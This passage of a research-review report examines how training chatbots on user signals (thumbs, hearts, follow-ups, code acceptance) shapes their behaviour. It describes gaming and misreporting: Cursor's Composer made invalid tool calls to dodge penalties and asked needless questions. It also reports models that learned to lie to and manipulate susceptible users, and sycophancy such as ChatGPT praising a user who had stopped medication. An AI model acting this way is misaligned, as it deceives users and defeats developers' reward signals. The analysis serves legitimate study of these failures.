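Most real users would probably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only some users "gameable," meaning that harmful behavior could win their approval. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

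Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement and the other 980 give one to sound advice. A model gets 980 thumbs-up if it gives everyone sound advice, 20 if it encourages everyone, and all 1,000 if it can tell the groups apart and responds accordingly. A company watching the average would see approval rise by only two percentage points and might take this for better personalization. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

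The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed in standard safety data, which contain examples of better and worse answers to risky requests. The safety data did little to reduce harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. One plausible reason is that the safety data contained few conversations like those with gameable users, so the two signals rarely conflicted in those conversations.

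The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this subtler manipulation. In the drug and violence setting, the judge recognized harmful replies well, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through.

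These results show what training can do when users behave like the simulated ones, but not how many real users behave that way. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their settings are unrealistic. The effect also appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. ChatGPT's April 2025 update, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its training, offers a comparison with real users.

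### What follow-up messages reveal

Users can say what was wrong with an answer in a follow-up message, which gives more detail than a thumbs-down or a missing heart. Researchers often study such messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and OpenAI's older GPT models.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that in longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, mostly negative. Praise was a poor training signal. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in a second dataset, many came from users who praised a model for breaking its safety rules.

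Using complaints to rewrite training answers helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. For one model trained on WildChat data, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered it on a test of longer, more detailed requests from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints train a model to guess at unstated wishes, which can hurt performance when the request is already clear.

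Some of the noise may come from errors in detecting feedback. On fully labeled conversations, the detector found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

In a reply to this study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the evaluation. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them with and without feedback. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with feedback and 43% without it. A larger model fixed 96% with feedback and 86% without it. But when a judge model compared the larger model's revisions, it preferred the one made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, and the rest were ties. Even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 55% of the time.

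This is good evidence that model judges can miss the value of feedback, and Liu and colleagues relied on such judges. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training a model on them, so their results don't show whether the feedback improves training. They also found that only 48% of real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model trained on the complaint might start giving everyone vegan recipes.

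Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train on follow-ups, without a judge or a reward model. Their method shows the model the user's next message and checks how this changes the probability of each token in its original answer. The training signal for a token is

log[ probability after seeing the follow-up / original probability ].

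Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and replies, "I said YES or NO only." If the probability of a token in the unwanted part falls from 0.5 to 0.05 after that reply, the training signal for that token is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes it less likely. After training on 14,000 conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five benchmarks, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A smaller model improved on some benchmarks but got slightly worse at difficult math and coding questions.

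The researchers show that, in an idealized case, this method maximizes what the user in the conversation wants, including any wish to be flattered. If people complain when a chatbot disagrees with them, the method should make it disagree less.

### A reward model from ordinary conversations

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages in WildChat. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The researchers used a language model to sort follow-ups by satisfaction and dropped the neutral ones, leaving 186,000 examples. To find more positive examples, they counted relevant follow-up questions as positive. This rule is close to the "replied" label that made BlenderBot more controversial, but none of their tests measured whether responses were provocative.

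Users also complained when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request. A second check found 572 of these complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels. This correction raised the share of test cases in which the smaller of the two reward models preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But the model's accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer over a refusal, fell from 97% to 72%.

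The larger reward model beat even bigger conventional ones on two tests that emphasize factual accuracy, but it scored 86% on a popular general benchmark where the best model scored 95%. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with it raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. Nearly all of the gain depended on scoring answers generated during training, since the average reached only 58.6 with answers written in advance.

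Peng and colleagues also trained better reward models when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. Using data from more users should average out individual quirks, but not errors the users share.

### Copied answers and accepted code

Users also give feedback without writing anything, for example by copying an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the absence of a copy means little, because people rarely copy casual conversation even when they enjoy it. Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of casual replies, but copy 50% of the factual answers they like and 5% of the casual replies they like. The copy rates are then 30% and 3%, so a reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad will rate factual answers ten times as highly as casual replies.

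Their method separately estimates how likely users are to like an answer and how likely they are to copy an answer they like. It worked well when tested on copying behavior simulated from rating data. In real data, developers would observe only the product of the two probabilities, so separating them depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

Coding assistants have a clearer signal, since programmers accept or reject each suggestion. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally optimized its Copilot assistant for acceptance rate, which can favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub then added other goals, including the number of accepted characters that remain in the code. An early version wrote overly long suggestions full of comments until GitHub penalized unnecessary comments. In the final version, accepted and retained characters rose by 20% and the acceptance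 rate by 12%.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that whether people accept a suggestion also depends partly on their coding habits and the project, so one person may accept a suggestion that another would reject.

The code editor Cursor trains on these decisions within hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

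0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The version released in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before with a fifth fewer interruptions.

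Cursor later applied live training to Composer, an agent that edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept 2.3% more of its edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Composer also became 10% faster, which may explain part of the improvement. At Chai, one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

Composer learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. If an edit has a 40% chance of earning +1 and a 60% chance of earning −1, its expected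 reward is −0.2, so asking a question, which earns 0, is the better choice. A zero reward for not acting is useful in autocomplete, where making no suggestion is often right, but an agent's user has asked for work. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with live users, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. This argument is convincing for broken tool calls, but less so for a security flaw that nobody discovers for months.

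### Which signals oppose each other

A few studies have combined signals with different faults. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that shoppers' behavior and their criticisms in conversation were complementary, and that training on behavior first worked better than training on criticisms first. Most pairings remain untested. In the table below, "measured" means researchers tried the combination and recorded what happened to the side effect.

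| Signal | What it tracks | Documented side effect | Signal expected to oppose it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User replies | Willingness to continue | More controversial messages | Regeneration requests | Conjecture for controversy; the combination raised retention |
| Length of user's reply | Effort | More off-topic questions, slightly more controversy | Joy or positive sentiment | Measured: less controversy, mixed results for off-topic questions |
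| Joy in user's reply | Immediate pleasure | None clearly shown; may discourage serious subjects | Expert ratings of usefulness | Conjecture |
| At least two turns | Continued conversation | Favors a style that rarely led to a goodbye | Goodbye or thanks | Conjecture: tested separately, not combined |
| Thumbs-up | Immediate approval | Lies and targeted manipulation, in simulation | Judge model's veto | Measured in simulation: fewer lies, subtler steering |
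| Praise in follow-ups | Stated satisfaction | Rewards breaking safety rules | Safety ratings | Conjecture |
| Complaints in follow-ups | Unmet wishes | Bias against correct refusals | Check on whether the refusal was right | Measured: bias mostly removed, less accurate on harmless requests |
| Copying | Usefulness elsewhere | Overrates the kinds of answers people copy, in simulation | Complaints in follow-ups | Conjecture |
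| Accepted code suggestion | Immediate usefulness | Many short, simple suggestions | Characters kept in the code | Partly measured: both measures rose, alongside other changes |
| Reward for an agent's edits | Quality of code written | Needless questions in place of risky edits | Completion of the user's task | Conjecture |

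## Meta AI: heart reactions combined with helpfulness and safety rewards

Most of the studies in the previous section trained a chatbot on one signal at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta combined a reward based on users' heart reactions with two conventional rewards and tested the results on users of its Meta AI chatbot. Users can add a heart emoji by pressing and holding a message. The conventional rewards came from annotators' judgments of how helpful and how safe answers were.

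### Why Meta chose hearts

The researchers wanted a signal common enough to train on, easy to interpret, and related to whether users come back. They compared each user's reactions on the first day with whether that user was active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for factors including how many prompts the user sent and how often they generated images on the first day.

| First-day signal, if ten percentage points higher | Change in odds of retention |
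|---|---|
| Hearts | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

The odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning. If 40% of users normally return, the odds are 0.67. An 8% increase raises the odds to 0.72, which means about 42% of users return.

This is only a correlation. Someone who likes the chatbot on the first day will probably give more hearts and also come back more often, even if the hearted messages don't bring them back. Controlling for the number of prompts accounts for how much people used the chatbot, but not for how much they liked it. A randomized test could settle the question, as at Pinterest, but Han and colleagues report only how Meta's randomized live test affected hearts and the chatbot's behavior, not retention.

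Even if the relation were entirely causal, the implied gain in retention would be tiny. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a difference of ten percentage points is enormous. Meta's most successful model raised the rate by 0.028 percentage points. If the analysis measured hearts as a share of messages, that increase would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

### Training a model to predict hearts

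The heart reward model is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It takes up to ten turns of a conversation and predicts whether the latest message will get a heart. Meta trained it on a million examples and, because hearts are rare, raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%.

Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, although users presumably liked many of those messages. As with the copying that Wang and colleagues studied, this labeling can make the model overrate the kinds of messages that people tend to react to. Hearts were most common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bonded with the AI, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly.

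Hearts also come from separate conversations, whereas annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. A model trained on hearts could therefore learn which topics attract hearts rather than which answers are better. To test this, the researchers kept only one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. This is mildly reassuring, but the labels in that dataset were all judgments of the answers, while a heart may depend more on the user's mood or the topic.

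The heart model scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Meta also used it to score answers from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions on them. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong.

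None of these ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation could have broken down once Meta started optimizing for them, but it seems to have held up fairly well. In the two models Meta then trained on hearts, the average predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, and live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, respectively. Both predictions are within the margin of error of the live results. The problems that followed therefore came mostly from the kinds of responses that earn hearts, and less from errors in predicting hearts.

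The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues expected it to be useful only for improving tone or style, and they recommend combining it with separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety when using it to approve new models.

### Three models with different weights on hearts

Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using a variant of the method in *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024). This method gives each goal its own prompts and reward model. Xu and colleagues argue that a single weighted sum of rewards can't suit every prompt. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work well for ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones.

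At each step, the chatbot writes four answers to a prompt. The reward model for that set of prompts picks the best one, and training makes that answer more likely. Meta ran about 10,000 steps with 128 examples each, using a KL penalty for drift. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed the same in all three versions:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
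| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live hearts, relative to baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live test randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, a million baseline answers would get about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version would get 1,097, and the aggressive version would get 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the aggressive version's gain runs from 19% to 37%, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

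The moderate version's gain is less certain. Its interval runs from 0.7% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though many users must have sent several. Some people give hearts freely and others never do, so the true uncertainty is larger. If the standard error were 10% larger, the gain would no longer be statistically significant.

Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because this kind of reward model has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, which means annotators would be expected to prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. The loss is therefore smaller than "16%" makes it sound, but it is still a real loss from a change meant to please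 users.

Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in both versions, and the researchers give no margin of error. They write in the introduction that the training increased heart reactions while "maintaining helpfulness and safety." That seems too generous, at least for the aggressive version.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The warmer tone may have made the chatbot less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training raised error rates by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 when the user had stated a belief. Han and colleagues did not report tests of accuracy or sycophancy, so it is unclear whether training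 on hearts had a similar effect.

### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

People often gave hearts to end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart in the training data. The reward model learned this pattern and gave farewells high scores, and the chatbot then learned to say goodbye more often.

The model sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the high-scoring answer said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version replied with a new goodbye each time. This happened most when the prompt was unclear or contained no instruction.

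Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. For example, when a user said their day was going badly, the baseline asked what was on their mind. The answer that scored higher for hearts instead offered encouragement and a list of resources.

Han and colleagues saw repeated goodbyes only in the aggressive version and reported no visible reward hacking in the moderate one. But the moderate version's behavior had started to change in the same way. Its share of responses containing "bye" nearly tripled, and its follow-up questions fell by as much as the aggressive version's. Its increase in farewells was about 60% of the aggressive version's, but its gain in hearts was only about 35% as large. Lowering the weight therefore made the problem harder to see but did not improve the trade-off between hearts and farewells.

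The extra farewells probably contributed little to the gain in hearts. If messages containing "bye" kept getting hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, compared with the total gain of 28%. Other closing phrases, such as "take care," may also have contributed. But most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone, so Meta could likely have prevented the farewells without losing many hearts.

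Training picks the highest-scoring answer, however narrow the lead, so it can amplify a small advantage. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's draft answers are farewells and the heart model always scores them highest. The chance that at least one of four drafts is a farewell is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, so farewells would make up about 4% of the chosen answers. More training steps would increase the share further, until the KL penalty or the other rewards stopped it.

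### Why the other rewards did not prevent it

A helpfulness model should give a low score to a goodbye in the middle of a conversation. But each reward model had its own prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently never scored the answers to the prompts used for the heart reward. Han and colleagues don't say this directly, but it is a fairly safe inference from their description of the setup.

Suppose a user types "ok" and the chatbot drafts two answers, one asking what the user would like to do next and the other saying goodbye. If only the heart model ranks them, the goodbye ranks higher whatever the weights are. Lowering the weight on hearts makes the chatbot learn more slowly from that ranking but doesn't change it.

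Now suppose both models score both answers on comparable scales, and the question is one point better on helpfulness while the goodbye is one point better on hearts. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, the question's total is 0.4 points higher. The cancellation in the first section's linear model requires this kind of sum, where every signal scores the same item. Meta's method instead added up training updates from different prompts.

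The helpfulness and safety rewards could still influence answers to the heart prompts, because all three rewards trained the same chatbot. The fall in the helpfulness score shows that the goals interfered. But a chatbot can learn to behave differently on different kinds of prompts, as in the earlier simulations where a model encouraged harmful behavior only in users who rewarded it. The helpfulness prompts were mostly instructions and reasoning problems, so a chatbot could answer them properly and still say goodbye to a user who typed "ok." This fits the finding that the hack was most common on unclear prompts.

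The researchers found it important to use each reward model on the kind of prompt it had been trained for, so they had reason to keep the prompts separate. A helpfulness model trained on instructions and general conversation may judge role-play poorly. Scoring every answer with every model would have prevented some errors but introduced others.

None of the three rewards directly measured whether the user wanted to keep talking. Rewarding replies had made BlenderBot ask more off-topic questions, so combining hearts with a prediction that the user will continue might reduce both premature goodbyes and needless questions. Meta did not test this combination.

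### Hearts and refusals

The heart model was also biased against refusals, and the setup handled this poorly. People rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request, even when the refusal is right, so the model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores.

Meta tried using a small safety classifier to remove training examples that taught this bias, but this barely helped. The researchers then left most of the data unfiltered, including hostile examples, and relied on the safety reward to correct the bias. But the safety reward had its own prompts, which were deliberate attempts to get harmful answers. If an ordinary user's risky request appeared among the heart prompts, only the heart model would have ranked the answers, and it might have favored one that complied. This could explain some of the increase in safety violations.

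Correcting labels had removed most of a similar bias from the WildChat reward model. Filtering may have worked less well at Meta because it can only remove misleading examples, not add refusals that deserve a high score.

### Rewarding hearts only when an answer is helpful

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect the helpfulness model to give a goodbye a high score when the user is leaving, but not when the chatbot repeats it every turn. Their proposal would make helpfulness a constraint, an approach that other researchers have tested in language model training.

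Meta already had most of what it needed to filter out such answers. In Xu and colleagues' method, automatic judges can discard answers that break a rule before the reward model ranks the rest. Han and colleagues used a variant of this method but describe no such judge for the heart prompts. If the rule were a minimum helpfulness score, the judge would discard the goodbye to "ok" before the heart model ranked the answers.

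The remedy would probably do less about the change in tone, because an answer can be helpful enough to pass and still flatter the user, and annotators may like some flattery too. The remedy also wouldn't protect valid refusals unless the rule covered safety too.

### Meta's later work on AI characters

Meta later reached a more pessimistic conclusion about training on reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained other models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would continue within ten minutes, but concluded that these predictors were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because the chatbot could exploit their biases.

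One was an "ending bias" similar to the one behind Meta AI's goodbyes. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. They also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the reward model undervalued questions. This may also help explain why Meta AI asked fewer of them. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions from the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer.

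Nie and colleagues made annotators' preferences the main reward and kept only two of the user signals, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation. They ranked candidate answers using these signals alongside the main reward, then trained the chatbot to imitate the best ones. The continuation signal should also lower the scores of answers that say goodbye too early, although the team says it chose these two signals because they were the most consistent and reliable.

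Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in week-long tests. The tests don't show how much the user signals contributed and wouldn't reveal harm from conversations that people find hard to stop.

Version 12, the exception, gave the team another reason for caution. A reward model trained on user traffic rated its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep the preference rate below 65%. This check can work even if both models are inaccurate, as long as their errors differ.

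### Many predicted behaviors on one answer

The startup Slingshot AI tried a broader combination on Ash, its mental health support chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict 39 user behaviors, including gaining an insight, complaining, leaving the session and returning days later. They scored each candidate answer with a weighted sum of 26 of these predictions, whereas Meta did not apply all three of its rewards to the same answer.

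In tests with simulated users, ranking answers only by predicted return visits produced less than half the combination's gain in predicted retention. Those predictions hardly differed between candidate answers. Rewarding agreement alone produced 95% of the combination's gain, but rewards of this kind made users write shorter messages, which the researchers interpreted as users disclosing less. Rewarding only long messages made users express more distress. The combination increased appreciation and positive feelings without significantly changing distress.

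The team also tried rewarding 17 signals together, weighting them based on how closely each correlated with return visits, which is similar to how Meta chose hearts. This raised predicted retention less than rewarding agreement alone did. This is further reason to doubt that a signal's correlation with retention shows how useful it will be as a reward.

Slingshot then trained the chatbot to prefer the higher-scoring answers, and retention rose significantly in a live test. But training did not reproduce all the gains from ranking. In the simulations, users disengaged more often with every trained version that used a penalty for drift, even though the combined score marked answers down for disengagement. Reinforcement learning on the same score also lengthened the chatbot's messages from 116 to 253 words without adding much substance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a score that is safe for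 choosing among existing answers can still be unsafe as a training target.

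## ChatGPT: the April 2025 update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The chatbot became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI learned about the effects of its mix of signals mostly from public complaints, whereas Meta measured what happened as it gave heart reactions more weight.

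Most of the public details come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### What happened

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI typically tests many small changes separately, then combines them in a single model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data.

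OpenAI made many versions with slightly different training recipes, narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety tests, and then tried these on some users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases the previous version, GG |
| April 24–25 | OpenAI rolls out HH to all users |
| April 27 | OpenAI changes ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
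| April 28 | OpenAI starts returning users to GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| April 29 | OpenAI publishes a first, short explanation |
| May 2 | OpenAI publishes its fuller account |

When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential." In a more worrying exchange cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth." OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

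### The cause OpenAI gave

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. The changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." Thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could plausibly help a model single out susceptible users, as models did in the simulations by Williams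 and colleagues.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Lowering that weight might be enough if it was too high, but if the changes were harmful in combination, they need to be tested together.

Outsiders can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth because OpenAI has not published the weights, the components of the primary reward, or how much each change contributed.

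The thumbs reward may also not have been the only cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which would include GG, the version OpenAI went back to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic. But OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes using thumbs data to teach its models as a normal practice, so GG may have learned from that data in some other way.

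ChatGPT's standing instructions, called the system message, may have contributed too. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

### How acceptable changes can add up

Suppose a primary reward gives sycophancy a score of −1, while each of two new signals gives it +2. If developers add one new signal with a weight of 0.2 and reduce the primary reward's weight to 0.8, the net score is −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training still discourages sycophancy. The same is true if they add only the other signal. If they add both and reduce the primary weight to 0.6, the net score is −0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = +0.2, and training now encourages sycophancy.

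The formula in the first section shows how much this could change the model. Suppose sycophantic and plain answers start out equally common and are otherwise equally good, and the penalty for drift has a strength of β = 0.2:

| Rewards | Net score for sycophancy | Share of sycophantic answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | −1.0 | 0.7% |
| Primary and one new signal | −0.4 | 12% |
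| Primary and both new signals | +0.2 | 73% |

Adding the second signal contributes another +0.4 and reduces the primary reward's weight. If that weight had stayed at 0.8, the net score would have been zero.

With a weight of w on the primary reward and the rest on signals like these, the net score is −w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − 3w. This is negative only if w is above two thirds, so the combined weight of the new signals must stay below one third. Limiting each signal separately would not be enough. A reward can also lose influence while its weight stays the same if the other rewards vary more between answers. Similarly, YouTube's fixed weights produced different results when its predictions changed.

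Each change in the example is harmful on its own, raising the share of sycophantic answers from 0.7% to 12%. A test for sycophancy would have detected this increase, but a test of whether users liked the answers might have counted it as an improvement. The example is simpler than OpenAI's case, which also involved memory and fresher data. These are not rewards, but they could still have moved the model toward sycophancy.

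### Why the launch checks missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as math and coding, safety tests, hands-on trials by experts, and A/B tests with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

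The A/B tests used thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they overrated flattery, as the new reward did. Suppose an update makes answers one point worse, but the added flattery leads users to rate them two points too high. The test would show a one-point gain. Testing more users would only make OpenAI more confident in that result, and a model that flattered more effectively would have scored even better.

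Retention didn't reveal the problem either. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who had HH were more likely to come back each day. A longer test might have had a different result, as one did at Facebook when it removed quality terms, or flattery may simply bring people back.

The A/B tests also helped choose the model. If five versions differ only by chance on a normally distributed measure, the best will score about 1.2 standard deviations above average. When the measure rewards flattery, this selection favors the more flattering versions. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, describes this risk but puts the pressure at a weak one bit or so per proposed update. That seems right for A/B tests alone. In April, though, the selection came after training on a similar signal, so it could add to an existing bias.

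The hands-on trials came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI says some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off," but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged." But the Times reports that, according to a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, the team had told colleagues that HH felt off. It was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call."

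The A/B tests and the public reaction may reflect different people, which could explain why they seem to conflict. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, and a vocal minority can dislike a model that the average user prefers. Some users later complained that GPT-5, a less flattering model, felt cold.

### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, try some updates on volunteers first, give more weight to hands-on trials, and announce even subtle updates. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B tests looked good. The last promise is probably the most valuable, because it lets OpenAI overrule user approval using evidence that is prone to different errors.

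OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward, or even to limit its weight. It could have used the data only to evaluate models, although the A/B tests show that approval can mislead in evaluation too. OpenAI argues that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is reasonable and fits Chai's experience with star ratings, but users also complain about correct refusals, so negative feedback needs checking as well.

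In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and said it would heavily weight long-term satisfaction instead, but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

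### How OpenAI has used signals since

OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, which directly counters the error. In the invented example, suppose developers move 0.1 of the primary reward's weight to a detector that scores sycophancy at −5. The net score becomes −0.5 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training discourages sycophancy again. This only works for sycophancy that the detector recognizes, and the judge model that Williams and colleagues used as a filter often missed subtler manipulation.

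GPT-5 still uses user signals in its router, which sends each question to either the fast model or the slower reasoning model. OpenAI trains the router continuously on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. If users preferred the more flattering model, the router could learn to choose it more often. But the two models had similar sycophancy scores, which would limit the damage.

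OpenAI has said less about how it uses thumbs data. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it "changed how we use feedback" after the April update but gives no details. It says it cares less about time spent than about whether users accomplished what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

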